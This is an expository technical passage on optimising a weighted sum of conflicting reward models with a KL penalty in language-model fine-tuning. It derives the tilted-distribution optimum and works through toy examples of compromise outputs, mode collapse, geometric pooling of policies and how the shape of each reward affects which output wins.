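# Optimising a weighted sum of conflicting reward models, and why it settles on one compromise output

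## Reward models, weighted sums and the KL penalty

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually adjust it by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring function grades them, and an algorithm makes answers with high grades more probable. Many training runs use more than one scoring function, such as one for helpfulness and another for safety. Developers commonly multiply each score by a fixed weight and train the model on the sum. When the scores conflict, the model can settle on a compromise answer that none of the scoring functions ranks highest.

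A *policy* is the probability distribution over outputs that a model produces for a given prompt. Real models build an answer token by token, but *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the whole text as one output, which doesn't change the mathematics of the optimum. A *reward model* is a function that scores an output. To build one, developers usually show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit scores under the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one output to another equal the difference of their rewards. Reward models are used because the judgments they stand in for are expensive. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician's review of a drafted clinical note, which is far too expensive to repeat for every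 sample in a training run, so training uses a cheap surrogate.

### Why there are several rewards, and when they conflict

One reason to use several reward models is that a single answer has separate qualities. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) replaced one general preference model with a dozen narrow ones, for qualities such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, and in one variant combined them by a weighted sum. The weights came from a logistic regression on human preference data. Sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, because people preferred the more sycophantic answers in that data. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) has separate rewards for safety, medical accuracy and format.

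The other reason is that people differ. Korbak and colleagues collected agreement rates from well-known studies that train on human feedback. Annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time in one study and 72% in another. *LEMUR* (2026), which concerns control tasks rather than text, argues that one reward model cannot represent many different values, so it learns a separate model for each person or group and then looks for a compromise.

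Two rewards *conflict* on a prompt when no output is best for both. Even simple rewards can conflict. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses a helpfulness reward equal to the word count divided by 150, capped at 1, and a conciseness reward that favours shorter outputs. Neither is a learned model, so the conflict does not come from noisy reward models. An output is *Pareto-optimal* if no other output scores higher on one reward without scoring lower on another. When rewards conflict, there are normally several such outputs, and the rewards alone do not determine which to choose.

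*Linear scalarisation* combines the rewards into one number, a weighted sum with fixed weights. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), which proposes an alternative, calls this the "dominant practical workaround". The weights normally add up to 1, so with two rewards, $r_2$ has weight $w$ and $r_1$ has weight $1-w$.

### The objective and its optimum

Write $r_w(y)=\sum_i w_i r_i(y)$ for the total score of output $y$. Training looks for the policy $q$ that maximises

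$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r_w(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. The second term is the *KL penalty*, a cost of strength $\beta$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Developers include it, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comedy of Estimators*, to limit drift in the model's language, over-optimisation of an imperfect reward, and forgetting. (Some papers, that of Dandapanthula and colleagues among them, write $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity, so that a large $\beta$ there means a weak penalty.)

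The exact optimum takes only a few lines. The argument here follows Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Define

$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_w(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_w(y)/\beta}.$$

Take logarithms and solve for the reward: $r_w(y)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$. Substitute that into $J$. The two terms in $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves

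$$J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $q$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $q=p^*$. So $p^*$ is the unique optimum, and the objective for any other policy is lower by exactly $\beta$ times that policy's divergence from $p^*$. We call $p^*$ the *tilted distribution*, which is the reference policy multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and normalised. With many prompts, the same argument applies to each prompt separately. The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and the control theory of the 2000s, and remarks that work on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

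### What β does

A real pair of answers gives the shape of a small example. The experiments in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) include a request for sexually explicit text. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, the model refused outright. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness it still refused the explicit version but offered to write a romantic scene instead. (That method learns from preference data without reward models, but the weights do the same job.)

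Suppose there are only three possible outputs: A refuses, B offers something milder and C complies in full. The harmlessness reward $r_1$ is 1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C, and the helpfulness reward $r_2$ is 0, 0.7 and 1. These values are invented for the example. With equal weights, the weighted sums are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5. If the reference policy is uniform, the tilted distribution is as follows.

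| β | A: refuse | B: milder alternative | C: comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | 37.9% | 31.0% |
| 0.1 | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% |
| 0.05 | 1.8% | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.005% | 99.99% | 0.005% |

The rewards are the same in every row. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimum has an expected reward of 0.657 and a penalty of 0.043, which leaves a net of 0.614. Putting all the probability on B would raise the expected reward to 0.7, but the penalty would rise to 0.110 and the net would fall to 0.590. The uniform distribution has no penalty and a net of 0.567.

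The ratio of any two probabilities shows what is going on, because the normalising constant drops out:

$$\frac{p^*(y)}{p^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_w(y)-r_w(y')}{\beta}\right).$$

A reward gap of size $\beta$ multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7, and a gap of ten times $\beta$ multiplies them by about 22,000. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that small linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so a setting like $\beta=0.001$ leaves in effect one solution. They also conclude that outputs with equal rewards keep their ratio from the reference policy, however small $\beta$ gets. In the example, if the reference policy made refusal nine times as likely as compliance, the optimum at equal weights would keep that nine-to-one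 ratio in every row of the table.

The formula depends only on the ratio of reward to $\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the reference policy. Dymetman works this out for a reward that is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. To make 90% of outputs correct at the optimum, $\beta$ must be about 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right 50% of the time.

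Measurements on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, are consistent with the KL penalty preserving what the reference model already had. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a strong penalty ($\beta = 0.3$) on a planning task left the diversity score at 0.93, close to the starting policy's 0.91, and the model found at least one correct answer in eight tries 82.5% of the time. On a mathematical task, the same $\beta$ reduced that success rate to 20.7%, while a method that replays verified solutions reached 81.6%.

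### Adding scores and multiplying policies

The tilted distribution for a weighted sum can also be described as a product of policies, which explains how B got so much probability. Suppose we train one policy on each reward alone, with the same $\beta$ and reference. If we multiply their probabilities, each raised to its reward's weight, and normalise, we get exactly $p^*$, because exponentials turn sums into products. This operation is called *geometric pooling*. A *mixture* instead adds the probabilities of several policies, so each draw comes from one of them.

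In the example at $\beta=0.1$, the policy for harmlessness alone puts 95% on A and 5% on B, and the policy for helpfulness alone puts 95% on C and 5% on B. An even mixture of the two gives A and C about 48% each and leaves B at 5%. Geometric pooling gives B 79%. It multiplies the policies' probabilities, so an output can be likely only if no policy makes it extremely unlikely. A is nearly impossible under the helpfulness policy, and C is nearly impossible under the harmlessness policy.

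B is a *compromise output*. It lies between the outputs that the separate rewards prefer, and it scores highest on the weighted sum but not on any single reward. It has the highest total for any harmlessness weight between 0.3 and 0.7. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, the totals become 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, so refusal leads again, with 73% of the probability at $\beta=0.1$.

### Why no mixture is ever needed without the penalty

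When $\beta = 0$, the objective is $\sum_y q(y)\,r_w(y)$, which is linear in the policy $q$. It is the average of the total scores, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest score. If some output attains that score, then a *point mass* on that output, meaning a policy that gives it probability 1, is optimal.

Mixing outputs cannot raise the expected reward above that of the best single output, because a mixture's expected reward is the average of its parts' expected rewards. In the example, half refusal and half compliance scores 0.5, the same as either alone and less than B's 0.7. The mixture produces each reward model's highest-scoring output half the time, but the objective has no term that rewards this.

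None of this depends on how many rewards went into the sum. Williams points out that, in theory, a weighted sum is always equivalent to some single reward function. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that maximising the expected value of one scalar reward always leaves a deterministic policy among the optima.

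If two outputs tie for the highest total, every way of dividing probability between them is equally good, so infinitely many policies are optimal. The extreme case is *cancellation*, where opposed rewards sum to a constant and the total gives training no signal. With a KL penalty, the optimum under cancellation is the reference policy.

In practice, training favours some tied outputs over others. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that end up producing only a narrow subset of outputs, even when many earn equal or nearly equal reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity keeps falling without a KL term.

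Korbak and colleagues think a point mass is undesirable even when the reward is perfect, because nobody would want a language model that could write only one text, even if that text really were the best. They concede in a footnote that there is a case for wanting the single best output in translation or summarisation, though a full distribution still carries useful information about the model's uncertainty.

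### Three meanings of "collapse"

Researchers use the word for different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The objective may have a narrow optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues mean this when they argue that collapse follows from the objective as defined, whatever algorithm optimises it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to prove the opposite, with a corollary that if there is a KL penalty and the reference policy gives every output some probability, the optimum does too and so cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but the probability it guarantees can be tiny. In the last row of the table, refusal keeps a probability of about 45 in a million.

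Training may also leave the policy narrower than the optimum. Dymetman's demonstration uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 when the first and last match. Nine of the 27 sequences qualify, and at small $\beta$ the tilted distribution spreads over all nine. But the policy in the experiment chooses its last token based only on the second, so it cannot represent that target. At $\beta=0.2$ it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, although the other six matching sequences carry about 49% of the target's probability. At $\beta=0.1$ it puts 97% on 000 alone. When the policy class did contain the target, gradient descent from the reference still collapsed if $\beta$ was small enough.

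Training can also depart from the stated objective because of how the KL penalty is coded. Shah and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the penalty and found that only one gives an unbiased gradient. The popular algorithm GRPO made a different version common, and its gradient is biased, so it does not optimise the objective above.

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of diversity comes mainly from the direction of the KL divergence or from the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the direction, because training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$ rather than $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)$, and minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$ tends to concentrate the policy on one peak of the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues attribute it to the target itself. The derivation favours their explanation for a policy that can represent any distribution, since $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$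 then has its only minimum at $p^*$ and the optimal policy keeps all of the target's peaks. The direction does matter when the policy cannot reach the target, as in Dymetman's experiment. Both explanations could hold in the same training run.

A fall in entropy (a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is) is not enough to decide such cases. A model that moves probability from wrong answers to right ones loses entropy without necessarily losing any variety among the right ones (*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, 2026).

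Finally, the optimum may be a compromise, which depends on which outputs receive the probability, not on how narrowly it is concentrated. At $\beta=1$, the milder answer leads the example with only 38% of the probability, so the policy favours a compromise without narrowing much. At a harmlessness weight of 0.8 and $\beta=0.02$, more than 99% goes to refusal. This distribution is very narrow, but refusal is not a compromise because it is the output the harmlessness reward ranks first.

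A narrow optimum needs only one reward and a small $\beta$, and Dymetman's policy also narrowed when trained on a single reward. A compromise output by definition needs at least two rewards, but two conflicting rewards do not guarantee one. Had the milder answer scored 0.4 on both rewards instead of 0.7, either refusal or compliance would have had a higher total at every weight. Whether the weighted sum favours a compromise depends on how fast each reward falls away from the output it scores highest. This is easiest to see when the outputs are all the numbers between 0 and 1, with one reward highest at each end.

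## Two quadratic rewards on the unit interval

Suppose that the answers to some prompt differ only in length. Let $y$ be 0 for the shortest acceptable answer and 1 for the longest. One reward model prefers the shortest answer, the other prefers the longest, and each subtracts the squared distance from the length it prefers:

$$r_1(y)=-y^2,\qquad r_2(y)=-(1-y)^2.$$

Each reward is 0 at its preferred end and −1 at the opposite end. It falls slowly near the preferred end and faster farther away. Moving from 0 to 0.1 lowers $r_1$ by 0.01, while moving from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by 0.19. Nearly all the results below follow from this curvature.

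### Where the weighted sum is highest

Put weight $w$ on $r_2$ and $1-w$ on $r_1$, expand, and complete the square:

$$r_w(y)=-(1-w)y^2-w(1-y)^2=-y^2+2wy-w=-(y-w)^2-w(1-w).$$

The last term does not depend on $y$, so the maximum is at $y=w$. Equal weights give $y=1/2$, which maximises neither reward. A weight of 0.8 on $r_2$ gives $y=0.8$. In the earlier example with three outputs, the milder answer had the highest total only for harmlessness weights between 0.3 and 0.7. Here any two positive weights give a compromise output, which moves smoothly as the weights change.

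Every output in the interval is Pareto-optimal, because moving in either direction raises one reward and lowers the other. Each output also maximises the weighted sum for exactly one value of $w$, so choosing the weight is the same as choosing the length.

### What the KL penalty adds

Now add a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ with a uniform reference policy. The formula for the tilted distribution carries over from a finite list of outputs to an interval, as Dymetman shows, with integrals in place of sums. The constant $w(1-w)$ cancels when we normalise, which leaves

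$$p^*(y)\propto e^{-(y-w)^2/\beta},\qquad 0\le y\le 1.$$

A normal density with mean $w$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $e^{-(y-w)^2/2\sigma^2}$. Matching the exponents gives $\sigma^2=\beta/2$. The optimal policy is thus a normal distribution centred on $w$ with variance $\beta/2$, cut off at 0 and 1. For equal weights:

| β | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of outputs | Share within 0.05 of 1/2 |
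|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.206 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 52% |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 97% |

(Without the cut-offs, the standard deviation in the top row would be 0.224. When $w$ is near an end, the cut-off also moves the mean. At $w=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$ the peak is at 0.2 but the mean is about 0.27.)

Values of this size occur in practice. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which trains image models against a judge's binary verdicts, uses $\beta=0.01$ for generating images from text and $\beta=0.02$ for editing them. The comparison is rough because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. But with rewards that range over one unit, like these, $\beta=0.02$ would give a standard deviation of 0.1, a visible spread of lengths.

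A policy centred on $w$ with standard deviation $s$ loses $s^2$ in expected reward, because the variance is the expected squared distance from the centre. Halving its width raises its divergence from the uniform distribution by $\log 2$, whatever the initial width. At $\beta=0.01$, this adds about 0.007 to the divergence penalty. Halving from $s=0.2$ recovers 0.03 of reward, more than the added penalty, while halving from $s=0.07$ recovers less than 0.004. The optimal width minimises the sum of the lost reward and the penalty, $s^2+\beta\log(1/s)$ up to a constant, which gives $s^2=\beta/2$.

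A uniform reference policy keeps the peak exactly at $w$, but other reference policies move it. Suppose the reference is a normal distribution on the interval, with its peak at 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the model starts out fairly terse. At equal weights, the optimum then peaks at 0.25 for $\beta=0.1$, at 0.40 for $\beta=0.01$ and at 0.49 for $\beta=0.001$, because the reward has more influence relative to the reference as $\beta$ shrinks. With a penalty of ordinary strength, the result is a compromise between the two rewards and the starting model.

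### When the policy becomes a single output

In the quadratic example, the policy is centred on $w$, the weighted average of 0 and 1, but it collapses onto $w$ only when $\beta$ is zero. The common statement that training on a sum of conflicting rewards collapses the model onto the average output is therefore loose. GX-Chen and colleagues make a similar statement in their paper on reward uncertainty, where they write that standard training often collapses a policy to "average, non-specialized behaviour".

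With any positive $\beta$, a point mass is the worst possible policy here. If we spread the probability evenly over a strip of width $\varepsilon$ around $w$, the density is $1/\varepsilon$, so the divergence from the uniform distribution is $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which grows without limit as the strip narrows. A point mass therefore has infinite divergence, so its objective is minus infinity. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) includes this case in its proof that the tilted distribution is optimal on general output spaces. At $\beta=0.01$ and equal weights, the tilted distribution has an expected reward of −0.255 and a penalty of 0.012, for a net of −0.267. The uniform policy, which has no penalty, has a net of −0.333.

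The divergence is infinite here because the outputs form a continuum. Texts are discrete, so a point mass on one text has a finite divergence, equal to minus the logarithm of that text's probability under the reference policy. The point mass still isn't optimal, because the tilted distribution gives some probability to every text that has nonzero probability under the reference policy.

As $\beta$ goes to 0, the share of outputs outside any fixed distance from $w$ goes to 0, so the policy approaches a point mass on $w$ but never reaches it. Its divergence from the reference grows like $\tfrac12\log(1/\beta)$, which is slow enough that $\beta$ times the divergence still goes to 0. The limit is a single output only because the parabola has a single peak. For the yes-or-no rewards that Dymetman studies, the corresponding limit is the reference policy with the invalid outputs filtered out, which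 can be as varied as the reference policy was.

At $\beta=0$ there is no penalty, so the point mass is optimal. For a weighted sum with a unique best output, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* shows that a policy's expected score falls short of the maximum by at most a constant times the probability it puts on other outputs. The paper concludes that near-certainty on the best output is necessary and sufficient for a nearly optimal score, but the bound supports only sufficiency. At $\beta=0.001$, for example, the normal distribution above gives the exact number $w$ a probability of zero, as every continuous distribution does, yet its expected reward is only 0.0005 below the maximum. The same can happen with text when many slightly different answers have almost the same score.

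The drawback of a narrow policy appears only when the weights change. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that, if the penalty is weak enough, a policy trained for one set of weights is suboptimal for any other set with a different best output. In the quadratic example, the output $w$ scores $(w-w')^2$ below the best one for someone whose weight is $w'$, so a policy trained at 0.5 loses 0.09 for a person whose weight is 0.8. The paper recommends leaving the weights out of the generator and selecting among its outputs once the weights are known. That works only if the generator still produces the outputs that would be selected. For a policy trained at equal weights with $\beta=0.001$, an output of 0.8 is more than 13 standard deviations from the centre.

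### The compromise as a product of two policies

Geometric pooling of the policies trained on each reward alone gives the tilted distribution for the weighted sum, and the proof takes one line. Call the two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Each is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ times the exponential of its own reward over $\beta$, so

$$\pi_1^{\,1-w}\,\pi_2^{\,w}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,(1-w)+w}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(1-w)r_1+w\,r_2}{\beta}\right)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_w/\beta}.$$

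The right-hand side, once normalised, is the tilted distribution. The proof works for any rewards and any number of them, provided that $\beta$ and the reference policy are the same throughout and the weights add up to 1. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive the rewards from the policies instead. Each trained policy determines its reward up to a constant, through $r_i=\beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\text{const}$, so the trained policies and the reference policy are enough to find the optimum for any weights, without the reward models.

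In the quadratic example at $\beta=0.01$, $\pi_1$ is half of a bell curve with its peak at 0, and 95% of its outputs are below 0.14. $\pi_2$ is the mirror image, with its peak at 1. The table gives densities as fractions of the peak density, which is the same for $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The pooled values are shown before normalisation.

| | y = 0 | y = 1/2 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_1$ | 1 | $e^{-25}$ | $e^{-100}$ |
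| $\pi_2$ | $e^{-100}$ | $e^{-25}$ | 1 |
| Geometric pooling, equal weights | $e^{-50}$ | $e^{-25}$ | $e^{-50}$ |
| Equal mixture | 1/2 | $e^{-25}$ | 1/2 |

At 1/2, each policy's density is about 14 trillionths of its peak, yet the pooled policy's density is highest there. Pooling with equal weights averages the logarithms of the densities, which gives −25 at 1/2 and −50 at either end before normalisation. The pooled density at 1/2 is therefore $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, times the density at either end. The policy $\pi_1$ produces an output of 1/2 or more about once in 650 billion draws, while the pooled policy does so half the time.

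The equal mixture averages the densities themselves. It has a peak at each end and almost no probability mass in the middle, so nearly every draw is either short or long.

The pooled policy is also the closest to both separate policies in a particular sense. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses the identity

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_i)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{pool}})-\log\!\int\prod_i \pi_i^{\alpha_i}(y)\,dy,$$

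where the $\alpha_i$ are the weights and $\pi_{\mathrm{pool}}$ is the normalised product. The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the weighted average divergence is smallest when $q$ is the pooled policy. In the example that minimum is 24.3, and the equal mixture has an average divergence of 43.7. If we measure $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,q)$ instead, the order reverses. The mixture is then the minimum, at 0.69, and the pooled policy has 20.1. Both can claim to be an average of the two policies, and the direction of the divergence decides between them.

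The direction of the penalty in the training objective has much less effect on where the peak is. Shi and colleagues cover a family of penalties that includes the reversed KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,q)$. Throughout the family, the ratio of the optimal policy to the reference rises with the weighted reward, so the quadratic example with a uniform reference still peaks at $w$. Reversing the divergence does change the shape of the density, which becomes proportional to $1/(c+(y-w)^2)$ for some constant $c$ and has heavier tails than a normal distribution. This fits the conclusion in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the choice of penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence being minimised.

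Geometric pooling depends entirely on those tiny tail probabilities. If $\beta$ is zero, $\pi_1$ is a point mass on 0, $\pi_2$ is a point mass on 1, and their product is zero everywhere. Shi and colleagues give an example with four outputs. One reward gives +1 to output A and −1 to B, and the other does the reverse. Of the remaining outputs C and D, one scores 1/2 on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both. With equal weights, the output that scores 1/2 is best, although neither reward ranks it first. Without a penalty, the two trained policies are point masses on A and B whether the best output is C or D, so no method that uses only the policies can find it in both cases. With a KL penalty, C and D keep small probabilities that depend on their rewards, and the product recovers the best output.

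Recovering it in practice requires the small probabilities to be accurate. Shi and colleagues bound the loss from imperfectly trained policies by $2e^{C}L$, where $L$ is the largest error in the log-probabilities and $C$ limits how far the reference policy diverges from the trained ones. They regard $C$ as small because developers usually stop training early. In the quadratic example at $\beta=0.01$, $C$ is at least 30.9 and $e^{C}$ is more than $10^{13}$, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Training directly on the weighted sum has the same optimum but avoids this problem, because the weighted sum scores outputs near 1/2 whenever the policy produces them.

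The identity also treats an answer as a single choice, whereas a language model chooses one token at a time. Multiplying two models' probabilities token by token differs from multiplying their probabilities for whole texts, because each step has its own normalising constant. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) derives the exact correction for sequential decisions. The correction lowers the value of each action according to how much the single-reward policies will disagree afterwards, measured by the logarithm of the same integral of the product.

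### Is the compromise mediocre?

At the output 1/2, each side loses 0.25, where the best possible loss is 0 and the worst is 1. Half of all possible outputs would give each side a higher reward, so the usual complaint that 1/2 is mediocre and satisfies neither side is fair by rank. Measured by reward, the output is a good deal better than mediocre for both sides.

The natural alternative is to flip a coin between 0 and 1, so that one side gets exactly what it wants each time. Each side then loses 0 half the time and 1 half the time, for an expected loss of 0.5. Both sides do better with the compromise because both rewards are concave, meaning that their curves bend downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the value of a concave function at the average of several points is at least the average of its values at those points.

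For quadratic rewards we can say exactly how much a lottery costs. If a lottery over outputs has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the expected losses are

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^2]=m^2+v,\qquad \mathbb{E}[(1-Y)^2]=(1-m)^2+v.$$

Replacing the lottery with its mean raises both expected rewards by $v$, so no lottery is Pareto-optimal if a fixed output is available. With unequal weights, a coin that gives 1 with probability $w$ and 0 otherwise has mean $w$ and variance $w(1-w)$, the constant left over when we completed the square. Replacing the coin with the fixed output $w$ therefore raises each expected reward by $w(1-w)$.

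| Arrangement | Expected loss on $r_1$ | Expected loss on $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each side gets its own output | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 every time | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pooled policy, β = 0.01 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| A uniformly random length | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Equal mixture of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, β = 0.01 | 0.449 | 0.449 |
| Coin flip between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even a length picked at random gives both sides a higher expected reward than the coin flip. The spread that the KL penalty leaves in the pooled policy lowers each side's expected reward by $\beta/2$, or 0.005 here. Diversity is therefore a small loss under these two rewards, and any argument for it has to rest on something other than them.

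Only the top row of the table beats the compromise, and it doesn't draw everyone's output from the same distribution. It requires either identifying which side is asking or offering several answers and letting each person pick. (If each person can choose between the results of two independent coin flips, each side's expected loss is 0.25, the same as with the compromise.) If everyone must get an answer of the same length, equal weights on these rewards give a result where neither side can do better without the other doing worse.

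In the quadratic example, 1/2 can be a bad answer only if the example's assumptions don't fit the case. Squared distance may misdescribe what people want. A reader who asked for one line may find half a page nearly as useless as a full page. That reader's reward falls steeply near the preferred end and then levels off, so it is not concave, and Jensen's inequality no longer supports choosing the middle. Or the quadratic rewards may be right, and the mistake is giving one output to people who could each have had their own.

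## The same interval with rewards of other shapes

With quadratic rewards, every pair of positive weights had its own compromise output because both reward curves bend downwards. Many other curves rank the outputs in the same order, from 0 to 1 for one reward and from 1 to 0 for the other. When these curves are added with the same weights, some leave the policy where it started, and others move it to one end of the interval.

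### Straight lines

Suppose that each reward falls at a constant rate from its preferred end:

$$r_1(y)=1-y,\qquad r_2(y)=y.$$

The weighted sum is $(1-w)+(2w-1)\,y$. At $w=1/2$ the two rewards cancel and the sum equals 1/2 for every output, so the tilted distribution is the reference policy at every value of $\beta$. Training then leaves the model unchanged, even if half the readers want one line and the other half want a full page.

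At any other weight, the weighted sum rises or falls steadily across the interval, so the best output is one of its endpoints. With a uniform reference policy, the optimal density is proportional to $e^{(2w-1)y/\beta}$. At $w=0.6$ and $\beta=0.01$, this is $e^{20y}$, and about 86% of outputs are above 0.9. The table compares the two shapes at $\beta=0.01$.

| Weight on $r_2$ | Mean output, quadratic | Mean output, linear | Share above 0.9, linear |
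|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 21% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 63% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 86% |

With linear rewards, a side with 40% of the weight gets almost nothing. A stronger penalty makes this less extreme. At $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.6 gives the same distribution as a weight of 0.51 in the table.

Both sides' expected rewards depend only on the mean length. At equal weights, each side earns 0.5 whether the model always answers 1/2, flips a coin between the ends or picks a length at random. The compromise beat the coin flip with quadratic rewards, but here it only matches it.

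Linear and quadratic rewards belong to one family, in which the loss is the distance to the preferred end raised to a power $p$. For $p>1$, setting the derivative of the weighted loss to zero gives

$$\frac{y}{1-y}=\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/(p-1)}.$$

At $w=0.6$ the best output is 0.55 for $p=3$, 0.60 for $p=2$, 0.69 for $p=1.5$ and 0.98 for $p=1.1$, so it moves gradually from compromise to majority rule as $p$ falls towards 1. For $p$ below 1 the best output is always at one end of the interval, even with equal weights.

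### Many people: the mean and the median

The linear rewards above equal 1 minus the absolute distance from the preferred end. Suppose now that many people each have an ideal length somewhere in the interval, and each person's loss is the absolute distance from that ideal. Lengthening the answer slightly increases the loss of everyone whose ideal is shorter and reduces the loss of everyone whose ideal is longer by the same amount. It therefore reduces the weighted total loss as long as more than half of the weight lies above the current answer, so the best output is the weighted median of the ideal lengths.

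With squared losses, each further step away from a person's ideal adds more loss than the one before. The total loss is lowest at the weighted mean of the ideals, where the total weighted distance to the ideals above equals the total to those below.

Suppose five people have equal weights and ideal lengths of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Absolute losses give the median, 0.2, and squared losses give the mean, 0.3. If the fifth person's ideal changes from 0.9 to 0.4, the mean drops to 0.2 and the median does not move. So "the average output" describes the result accurately only under squared losses. Under absolute losses, if people with more than half of the weight share an ideal length, the result is exactly that length, however far away the other ideals are.

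### Narrow peaks

Some readers have no use for an answer that is only roughly the right length. A Gaussian bump of width $s$ describes them:

$$r_1(y)=e^{-y^2/2s^2},\qquad r_2(y)=e^{-(1-y)^2/2s^2}.$$

A bump bends downwards within a distance $s$ of its top and upwards beyond that. The output 1/2 is half a unit from both tops. If $s$ is at least 1/2, the total at equal weights has one peak, in the middle. If $s$ is smaller, both curves bend upwards at 1/2, so the middle becomes a dip with a peak on each side. The peaks move apart quickly as the bumps narrow. They are at 0.15 and 0.85 for $s=0.45$, at 0.06 and 0.94 for $s=0.4$, and within 0.005 of the ends for $s=0.3$.

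A coin flip between the two ends now gives each side a higher expected reward than the compromise output 1/2, the reverse of the quadratic result. At $s=0.4$ the coin flip gives each side 0.52 and the compromise gives 0.46. At $s=0.1$ the figures are about 0.5 and 0.000004.

If $w$ rises to 0.6 and $s$ stays at 0.1, the total is 0.4 at the short end and 0.6 at the long end. With a uniform reference, the ratio of the densities at the two peaks is then $e^{0.2/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$ this is about 7, and 84% of outputs fall in the upper half of the interval. At $\beta=0.01$ it is about 485 million, and only about one output in 400 million is short. With quadratic rewards, the same weights and $\beta$ gave a policy centred on 0.6.

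At equal weights the two peaks have the same combined reward, so the optimum keeps the reference policy's ratio between them. If that ratio is nine to one in favour of short answers, developers could make the peaks equally likely by choosing $w$ so that $2w-1=\beta\log 9$, which gives $w=0.511$ at $\beta=0.01$. At $w=0.52$ the ratio is six to one in favour of long answers.

### Which outputs a fixed weight can select

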